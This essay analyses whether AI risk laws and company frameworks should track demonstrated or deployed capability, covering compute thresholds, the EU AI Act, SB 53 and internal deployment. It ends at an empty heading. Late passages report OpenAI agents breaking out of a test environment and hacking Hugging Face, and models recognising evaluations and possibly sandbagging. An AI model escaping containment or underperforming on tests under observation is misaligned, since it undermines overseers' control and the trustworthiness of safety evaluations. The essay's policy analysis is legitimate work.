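# Should AI risk policy track what the best systems have been shown to do, or what widely used systems do in practice?

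## What it means to track a demonstration or a deployment

AI risk policy consists of the laws, company commitments and testing routines meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it depends on an estimate of what AI systems can do, and that estimate can be based on either demonstrated or deployed capability. Demonstrated capability is the best performance a system has shown under favourable conditions, such as expert instructions, extra software tools and many attempts. Deployed capability is what a system achieves for its actual users, given their skill, budget, product and setting. The two measures can differ widely for the same technology at the same time.

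A clear case came from mathematics in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A solution carries a $1 million prize. *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) explains that the work was done by 10,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out many steps on their own, and that the public could not use this model. The proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the effort took about 88 hours and produced 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output. OpenAI has not disclosed how much the internal model cost to run, but that much output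 would cost about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI sells.

The public had more modest systems that month. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026), OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free ChatGPT users in August, while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol. Most users don't pay. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts paying customers, including business accounts, at about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Most ChatGPT requests are for everyday tasks. In OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and coding help makes up 4.6%.

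That autumn, a legislator drafting a rule could accurately have described AI either as a technology that solves famous open problems in mathematics or as one that gives practical advice and helps with letters. The two descriptions would have led to quite different rules.

### What regulators do with a reference point

A regulator who wants dangerous systems to have safeguards must decide which harms make a system dangerous and who must be able to cause a harm with it for that harm to count. These decisions enter policy through thresholds, evaluations and impact assessments, and serve a different purpose in each.

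A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule or a company policy requires new safeguards. (Existing laws and policies also use other triggers, such as the computing power used in training.) OpenAI has a threshold it labels "High" for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a document released with the model gpt-oss-120b, reports that the model did not reach that level. The meaning of this result depends on whether the model fell short when used casually or after a capable attacker's retraining. OpenAI had tested a version with adversarial fine-tuning, which is extra training of the kind an attacker might carry out, so the result is close to a measure of what the model can be shown to do, rather than what it does in ordinary use.

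An evaluation tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and the tester has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Much of this work is building a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Big Sleep, a system in which Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. A tester who had only chatted with the underlying model could easily have missed this ability.

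Elicitation also has no natural end. Once a model is released, thousands of outsiders try new scaffolds on it, and some get better results than the developer did. A government might combine the model with classified data that no tester ever had. Demonstrated capability is therefore only the best result so far, and later work may exceed it. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers have begun to narrow their evaluations to what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. This brings the evaluations closer to tracking deployment, though the actor may be a well-funded criminal group rather than a typical user.

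Impact assessments examine a particular use in a particular place. A hospital that wants software to draft discharge letters would consider its own patients and staff, who reads the drafts, and what happens when an error gets through. The best score anyone has obtained from the model would be of little help. But an assessment of present practice also becomes outdated, for instance when the supplier replaces the model or the staff start using the software for something else.

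### The stages of availability

Between a laboratory result and ordinary use a capability passes through several stages, and the developer's control over it changes at each.

An AI system usually begins as an internal model, which only the developer's own staff can run. Their use of it within the company, for research, coding or anything else, is called internal deployment, and outsiders learn about it when the company chooses to tell them. The Navier–Stokes model was at this stage in September and remained there on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented further results from an internal model and mentioned that the company was working towards a release.

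In many cases, the next stage is a restricted release. The developer gives access to selected customers, outside testers or government agencies, and it can set terms and monitor their use. With a public paid model, the developer does little selection, since anyone with a payment card can sign up. But it still controls the service, so it can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

A developer loses that last kind of control when it releases an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters (the "weights", or numbers adjusted during training) anyone can download. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter it. Safeguards are harder to maintain on such a model because users can train them away and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

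Routine use in an organisation depends more on the buyer than on the developer. Somebody has to connect the model to the firm's records, decide who checks the output and teach the staff what it is bad at. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar cite surveys in which companies are keen to experiment with AI but still worry about reliability, quality, governance and integration. Both run organisations that evaluate how AI performs in real-world use, so they have an interest in this diagnosis, but the list is a fair description of the problems a firm has to solve before it can rely on a model it has bought.

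The order of these stages is not fixed. Some developers publish a new model's weights straight away, some internal models are never released, and an office may keep using a product two generations old because it works. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, though legal definitions vary. It can be internal, on sale or available for download, so the term does not refer to a particular stage.

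### The access gap and the use gap

There are two gaps, with different causes, between what AI can do and what it does in practice, though people often speak of only one.

The access gap is the difference between the strongest model in existence and the strongest model that a given group can use. OpenAI's October results show this gap almost in isolation. According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT's Pro plan, so a Pro subscriber could have used that much computation on the same problem but didn't have access to the same model.

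The use gap is the difference between what a model can be made to do and what it does in ordinary use. The Navier–Stokes episode also has an example of this. Willison recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had worked on the problem for almost a year before OpenAI's effort began. They made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Plus subscribers also had a version of Sol, but the two mathematicians differed from them in the product they used it through, the time they put in, and above all what they already knew. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the breakthrough was theirs and how much was the model's. This is a general difficulty with the use gap, because any measurement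 is of a person and a model together. Nor should every simple request count as wasted ability, since someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs only a simple answer.

Both gaps vary between groups, so any estimate has to specify which group it covers. OpenAI's researchers have no access gap to OpenAI's best model. Subscribers have some gap, and free users have a larger one. A state-backed hacking team may have no better model than a subscriber has and still get far more out of it.

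The distinction matters because a rule can respond to one gap and miss the other. If a government makes developers hold back any model with advanced hacking skills for six months, it keeps an access gap open but doesn't affect someone who builds a better scaffold for a model already on sale. If a health regulator requires a clinician to check every AI-drafted letter, the rule governs how people use the tool but doesn't apply to a much stronger model that a developer is running internally.

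Narrowing one gap can also compensate for another, within limits. Goemans and colleagues describe a technique that uses more computation when a model answers. With it, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct performed about as well as larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An actor without access to a stronger model can sometimes match it by using more computation with a weaker one.

### One success rate, two meanings

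A single test score can support opposite conclusions, even when everyone agrees on which model and which users they are discussing. If a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task and tries ten times, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

An attacker trying to break into a computer network may need only one success. If failed attempts take little effort, go unnoticed and are easy to tell from the successful one, then the 97% figure describes the threat. A hospital with ten patients needs ten correct answers, and a doctor who gets one right answer mixed in with wrong or doubtful ones has no simple way to pick it out. To have a 97% chance of getting all ten cases right, the model would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time on each. Chowdhury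 and Kumar are referring to this second kind of reliability when they complain that AI products that do well on tests are unreliable at work.

The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, so that failing once doesn't change the chance of success on the next attempt. This assumption is often false. Suppose the 30% is an average over many tasks, and the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the rest, perhaps because it lacks some piece of knowledge. Ten attempts at a randomly chosen task then have a 30% chance of producing at least one success, and the same chance of producing ten. Repetition wouldn't help the attacker, and the hospital could rely on the model completely for the solvable tasks once it had identified them. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. To show where a system lies, an evaluator has to run the same task many times and publish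 more than the average success rate.

The value of repeated attempts also depends on how easy the results are to check. Mathematics is unusually well suited to them because a program like Lean can pick out a valid proof from thousands of invalid ones. Someone trying to grow a pathogen has no such program, and each check may take weeks of laboratory work.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A success rate describes the model, but policy usually concerns what changes when people gain access to it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Researchers usually measure it with a trial in which one group uses the model and a comparable group does not. In the essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner welcomes the fact that leading AI companies have started to run such trials on biological weapons. A model can score well on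 a difficult biology exam and still provide little uplift if the people in the trial could have found the same answers in a textbook, or if their main obstacle was poor laboratory technique. The result also depends on who takes part, since a novice and a trained virologist lack different knowledge and skills.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b. The result of such a comparison depends on the baseline, which changes as new models are released. If each model is compared with the one released just before it, each increase in risk may look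 small while the total increase over a few years is large.

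## What current laws and company policies use as their trigger

Whether a law covers an AI system rarely depends on a measured success rate or uplift. Such measurements are slow and expensive, and a developer needs to know whether a law applies before it has a finished model to test. Legislators have mostly relied on facts that are easier to establish: how much computing power went into training, how a model ranks against the best ones, how many people have access to it, and what an organisation uses it for. Capability thresholds appear mainly in AI companies' own safety policies, though some laws now require the largest companies to have such a policy.

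### Training compute

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", such as testing the models for serious risks and reporting incidents. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026), the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can now demand access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

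California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the demanding duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to the bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with Illinois's frontier law.

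Congress could displace all three. A House draft from June would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. None of these laws counts the computation used to run a model, such as when OpenAI's agents produced 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Nor would they count the extra computation that brought the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct up to the level of o3-mini. Better training methods can also reach the same level of ability with fewer operations, so a new model can stay below the threshold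 while an older model that is no more capable is above it.

*Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text at the front of the EU AI Act, describes compute as one of several "relevant approximations" of capability and the threshold as an initial one. It counts the main training run plus other computation, such as that used to produce synthetic training data. California's law counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model under the two laws.

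### Ranking against the best models

In the EU, the compute figure only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which is the underlying test. Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The test therefore depends on demonstrated capability, measured relative to other models. Read literally, it covers only models that match the current leaders, so a model could stop meeting it once a clearly better one is released.

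The presumption doesn't move in this way. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train in 2024 is still above that number in 2026, however much the leading models have advanced. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the July 2026 text still had the original figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law that amended the AI Act that month, contains no changes to Article 51 or to Article 52, which sets out the procedure.

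A developer that thinks the presumption is wrong can try to rebut it. Under Article 52, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, the Commission can reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the designation, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A fall in the model's ranking might well be such a reason.

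### Annex XIII: capability and reach in one test

The EU's second way into the category is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This route combines demonstrated capability and wide use in one legal test. The Commission must find that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities described above, and it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the criteria.

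The first three criteria describe how the developer made the model: (a) the number of parameters, (b) the quality or size of the data set, and (c) the training compute, which can also be indicated by cost, time or energy use. Criterion (d) is the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences. Criterion (e), which comes closest to demonstrated capability, covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it has. The last two criteria concern reach. Under (f), the Commission considers whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, and must presume that it does once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Criterion (g) is the number of registered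 end-users, with no threshold specified.

It matters that (e) includes tools, because much of a system's ability comes from its scaffold. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents states that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it is designated. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could therefore be designated because of what it can do with a scaffold like the one in Big Sleep.

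Crossing the 10,000 threshold establishes only a presumption about market impact, which is one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to weigh the rest. The Annex gives no weights and no rule for combining the criteria. The threshold also counts every firm the model is "made available to", so a firm that has an account and never opens it counts as much as one that runs its business on the model.

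Reach is a poor measure of deployed capability. A model satisfies (f) whether ten thousand firms use it to tidy up emails or to approve loans. The count measures how many organisations a fault could affect, but not what they get the model to do. It is also unreliable for open-weight models, because people can run a downloaded copy without registering with the developer.

The safer reading of the Act is that wide reach can justify designating a model as posing systemic risk if the model is already fairly capable, but not if it is mediocre. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the definition mentions reach only as one way for such a risk to affect the market. Recital 111 suggests that the Commission could designate a mediocre model just because many people use it, since it gives significant market impact due to reach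 as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But a recital helps courts interpret a law and doesn't override its articles. If the Commission designated an old, popular model on user numbers alone, the developer would have a good argument against the decision.

### What an organisation uses the system for

Another part of the EU Act classes AI systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose and takes no account of how advanced the model is. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, and a model that proves famous theorems is not high-risk unless somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes.

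According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then notify the regulator of the results.

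All of these items concern deployment. If a supplier replaces the underlying model with a much stronger one, the organisation has to update its assessment only if it considers that one of the listed items has changed, which in practice depends on somebody noticing. The duty also does not apply yet, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

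Since 2 December 2026, the same amendments have prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system for that purpose. It also does so if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. This standard excludes what an expert could achieve by retraining the model but includes what an ordinary ill-intentioned user could repeatedly get from the product. Of all the triggers in these laws, it is the closest to deployed capability, and it can apply before any harm occurs.

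### Company thresholds and the conduct of rivals

SB 53 connects the compute trigger to capability. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the company decides what level of ability counts as dangerous. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

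The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical also need them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give a novice meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Fixing the year is sensible because it keeps the baseline from rising with each new model.

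In the opposite direction, the same document lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had a similar provision, and using it would have committed the company to making the case for government regulation. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 made the comparison part of the threshold itself, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome.

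There is a real argument for these clauses, since strict safeguards on one product mostly burden its legitimate users if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But "comparable" can include a model that a rival has released only to selected customers, or through a service it could shut down next week, and neither is the same as putting the weights online. And if every company may respond to the least careful one, a single careless release can loosen safeguards across the industry, even with the condition that each stay a little stricter.

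SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion therefore covers information found in a textbook but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. A company can still include a clause about rivals in its framework, because the statutes leave the choice of safeguards largely to the company. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days.

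### Definitions that move with the frontier

Two influential definitions of "frontier" AI are designed to change as AI improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any general-purpose system that is at most a year behind the state of the art.

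Under both rules, a model can leave the category without changing. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, performed far worse than GPT-4, which was released on 14 March 2023. If GPT-4 was widely deployed from that day, GPT-3.5 stopped being a frontier model under the Forum's rule on 14 March 2024.

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, the model met the Forum's definition of a frontier model because it comfortably outperformed the models that had been on sale for a year. But OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored higher on most of the tests that OpenAI reported. By 16 April 2026 at the latest, when o3 had been out for a year, gpt-oss-120b no longer met the definition, although the copies people had downloaded could still do everything they could do in August 2025. The one-year allowance in *Frontier AI Auditing*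 gives about the same cutoff date.

Whether a moving definition is a defect depends on the policy's aim. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the companies at the leading edge, where the risks are least familiar, so it makes sense to drop old models and free the auditors for new ones. A fixed-capability target covers any model with a set ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, however old the model is. A moving definition is wrong for this second aim, because the pathogen is no less dangerous when the model is two years old.

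The Forum's rule and the auditing rule also differ on unreleased models. Only widely deployed models can move another model out of the Forum's category, so OpenAI's unreleased Navier–Stokes model did not change the status of any model on sale. If the "state of the art" in the auditing rule includes internal models, the year starts earlier, and outsiders may be unable to tell when.

California's legislators explicitly aimed SB 53 at the frontier. In the bill's findings, they describe a need to "track the frontier" while sparing smaller companies behind it. They add that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. The law drew on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group convened by the state's governor published in June 2025. The report recommended choosing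 thresholds to fit the purpose of each rule and having a way to revise them as the technology changes. It described training compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also warned against relying on a developer's size alone.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier. One obvious change would be to replace the compute threshold with a test of capability relative to the best current models. That would cover efficiently trained models that fall below the threshold. But the department must also consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A relative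 capability test does badly on all three, because the result depends on what rivals release in the meantime and on how hard testers work to draw out a model's capabilities. Compute will therefore probably remain the first filter, with capability tests determining what developers above the threshold have to do.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these triggers date from a time when developers built a model and then sold it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine models that developers use for long periods without selling them. Such a model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the company's code and computers. Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

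The first gap is unclear coverage of models used inside the company. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a transparency report starts only at release. Both also require large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The federal bill would require developers to hand over information on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that never leaves the developer's custody.

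The EU Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. It applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most working internal models in the EU would fall within the law, though they note that key boundaries are untested. The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but on their reading, speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't count as such research. A system built only to prove theorems would be more likely to qualify.

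The second gap comes from the timing of assessments. Each product release gives a regulator an occasion to check it, but an internal model can change daily through further training on company data, new tools or connections to other models. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March it may be considerably more capable, even though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and a model can change a lot in that time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties reassessment to events such as access to new tools, which suits the problem better, but the developer still judges whether a change matters.

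The third gap is that regulators know little about models used only inside the company. Users, reviewers and competitors notice what a public model does, but only the developer's staff can observe an internal one. California and New York receive summaries of the developer's assessments without the underlying test data, and cannot check them independently. In the EU, developers must provide a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, but for a purely internal model the regulator mainly gets a general description of the company's safety process. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but those reports arrive after something has gone wrong.

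Regulators' powers to demand more information are partly circular, because a regulator has to know that a powerful internal model exists before it can ask for details. New York reduces this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The state will then know which companies to ask, but not which models they are running. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the problem further by giving independent auditors confidential access to the whole company, including its internal models.

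## The case for tracking the most advanced demonstrations

Some researchers, company policy writers and commentators want policy to follow the best result anyone has obtained from an AI system, even if the system has not been released. They treat a demonstration as a forecast of what competitors, attackers and eventually the public will be able to do, and they want to use the time before then to prepare. Few of them claim that ordinary users already have the same ability. Their four arguments concern early warning, the spread of capabilities, determined attackers and irreversible harm. Each has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

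### Safeguards take time

Companies that publish frontier safety frameworks rely on the early-warning argument when they tie safeguards to capability thresholds. One premise is that safeguards take a long time to prepare. To block dangerous requests about pathogens, engineers have to build a filter, have people try to get past it, and adjust it until it stops blocking legitimate questions from biology students. If they started only after the first misuse, they would finish too late.

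Another premise is that people can learn from a demonstration what to prepare for, which is more true in some fields than in others. It holds well in software security. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes a wave of disclosures that some people call "Black October", in which frontier AI systems found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure. Defenders then had an urgent reason to repair the software before malicious actors used the same ability. Ball works for OpenAI but was giving his own views. The warning was useful because a report of a flaw identifies the program that needs repair. If a company announced that its model had become very good at virology, a health ministry would know much less about what to do.

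### What one developer can do, others can soon do

The most developed version of this argument concerns nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous technology from spreading. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has civilian uses but can also cause mass destruction. They worry most about "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and think rival great powers share an interest in keeping the strongest systems away from such groups and states.

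One proposal has three parts, each with a precedent in weapons control. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, much as they control fissile material. Developers would protect model weights from theft, as states protect other sensitive information. AI companies would also detect and refuse malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. Chip tracking and protection against theft have to work before a dangerous model's weights get out, because nobody can recall the copies. If a government waited for evidence of misuse, criminals would already have the weights. The strongest existing model is therefore the natural reference point for this policy.

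The argument assumes that others will reach the same ability and that governments can control something those others need to reach it. These assumptions are in tension. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. If a leading model needs less computation than people thought, followers can catch up more easily, but chip controls are a weaker way to stop them. The title of Toner's essay indicates that she considers nonproliferation the wrong approach to misuse.

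The disclosure also points to a problem with the compute thresholds in California and New York law. If Anthropic's totals include everything those laws count, most of its 2026 models were not "frontier models" under either law, although some of them advanced the frontier. This is a good reason to measure ability directly.

### Determined attackers

An average user's results are weak evidence of what a skilled and persistent attacker could get from the same model. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted to do serious harm, that would be 1,200 people, too few to affect any survey of ordinary use. OpenAI followed this reasoning when it retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might and tested the retrained model.

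The argument is persuasive, but it doesn't justify using the highest recorded result for every purpose. The Navier–Stokes effort, for example, took an enormous amount of computation on a model that no attacker had. For misuse, a better reference point is what a well-funded group could get from a model available to it. The narrower evaluations described by Goemans and colleagues estimate this. They still measure demonstrated capability, since a tester has to produce the result deliberately.

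### Harms that cannot be undone

Regulators of most products learn from accidents. They can recall a faulty car, compensate the injured and change the rules. This approach fails if the first accident is an epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer control, because the harm has already happened by the time there is evidence from use.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI alongside electricity and the internet. He then asks what would follow if they were wrong. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance of happening by 2028. AI might then rapidly gain abilities that strain the economy,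 the law and systems of government, and the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement might gain a lasting advantage over the rest.

Thompson notes that with earlier technologies, as in American meatpacking and coal mining, regulation normally caught up after a period of "safety chaos." Recursive self-improvement could leave no time for regulation to catch up. A government that accepts this premise has a case for extraordinary action, such as limiting what developers may train, before any harm appears in ordinary use. This year's products would be poor evidence about systems that are several generations ahead but might be only months away. The case is much weaker if improvement slows because experiments take time or chips run short, since ordinary regulation would then have longer to work.

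*AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated to break out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. No customer was using these agents, so a policy based only on what customers do with AI would have missed the danger until the agents reached someone else's computers.

### Promotion and false alarms

Companies choose which demonstrations to publish. If a company tries a model on many problems and announces only the ones the model solved, outsiders learn what it can do at its best but not how often it fails. Companies may also benefit from alarm about AI. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from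 it. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the public conversation of early September "absurd and irresponsible".

A company's interest in promoting its results is a good reason to check them, but it doesn't make them false. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who benefits. Promotion is a bigger problem for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as a statement that an unreleased model has become capable enough in biology to be dangerous.

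GPT-2 is the usual example of a false alarm. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, took ten tries, according to OpenAI. The company released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by later standards. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that it scored 32.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020 on which guessing would earn 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the same test.

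People who favour early warning reply that a false alarm usually does much less harm than a late one. Suppose a precaution causes a loss of F and would prevent a loss of L if the danger is real. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than F/L. If L is fifty times F, a probability above 2% is enough. With GPT-2, the false alarm delayed the full version of one model by nine months. Halting all frontier training would cause a far larger loss, and if L were only four times F, the probability would have to exceed 25%.

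The reply works well for small, reversible precautions, such as extra testing or a short delay, but less well for sweeping ones, because nobody knows L and an advocate can justify almost anything by assuming a large enough value. The formula also assumes that the precaution works, and it doesn't account for how repeated false alarms make people ignore the next alarm.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall an error in the other direction. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". A day later, after reading his remarks, Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A policy that tracked demonstrations would have had nothing to act on until the first reactor ran in December 1942, which was still more than two and a half years before the first bomb test. But the reactor was secret, so it gave no warning to anyone outside the project.

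### Abilities that testers miss

Demonstrations can also understate what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw the ability out, as would have happened if they had tested Big Sleep's model without the scaffold. Companies may have a reason not to try very hard to draw it out, because a high score can trigger expensive safeguards.

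*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to Understanding AI, scores on a test like MMLU start near the bottom, rise and then bunch near the top. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Once every leading model is close to that limit, the test cannot show which is best or whether the next one is much better.

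Developers and outside testers have also seen some models remark, in their written reasoning, that a task looks like an evaluation. Such a model might behave more carefully than it would in real work, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Testers can make the task look more like real work, or train the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps, but neither method guarantees that they will find everything. Failing to find a dangerous ability is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one, and a rule based on demonstrated capability should specify how hard testers must try.

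### The dispute over perplexity

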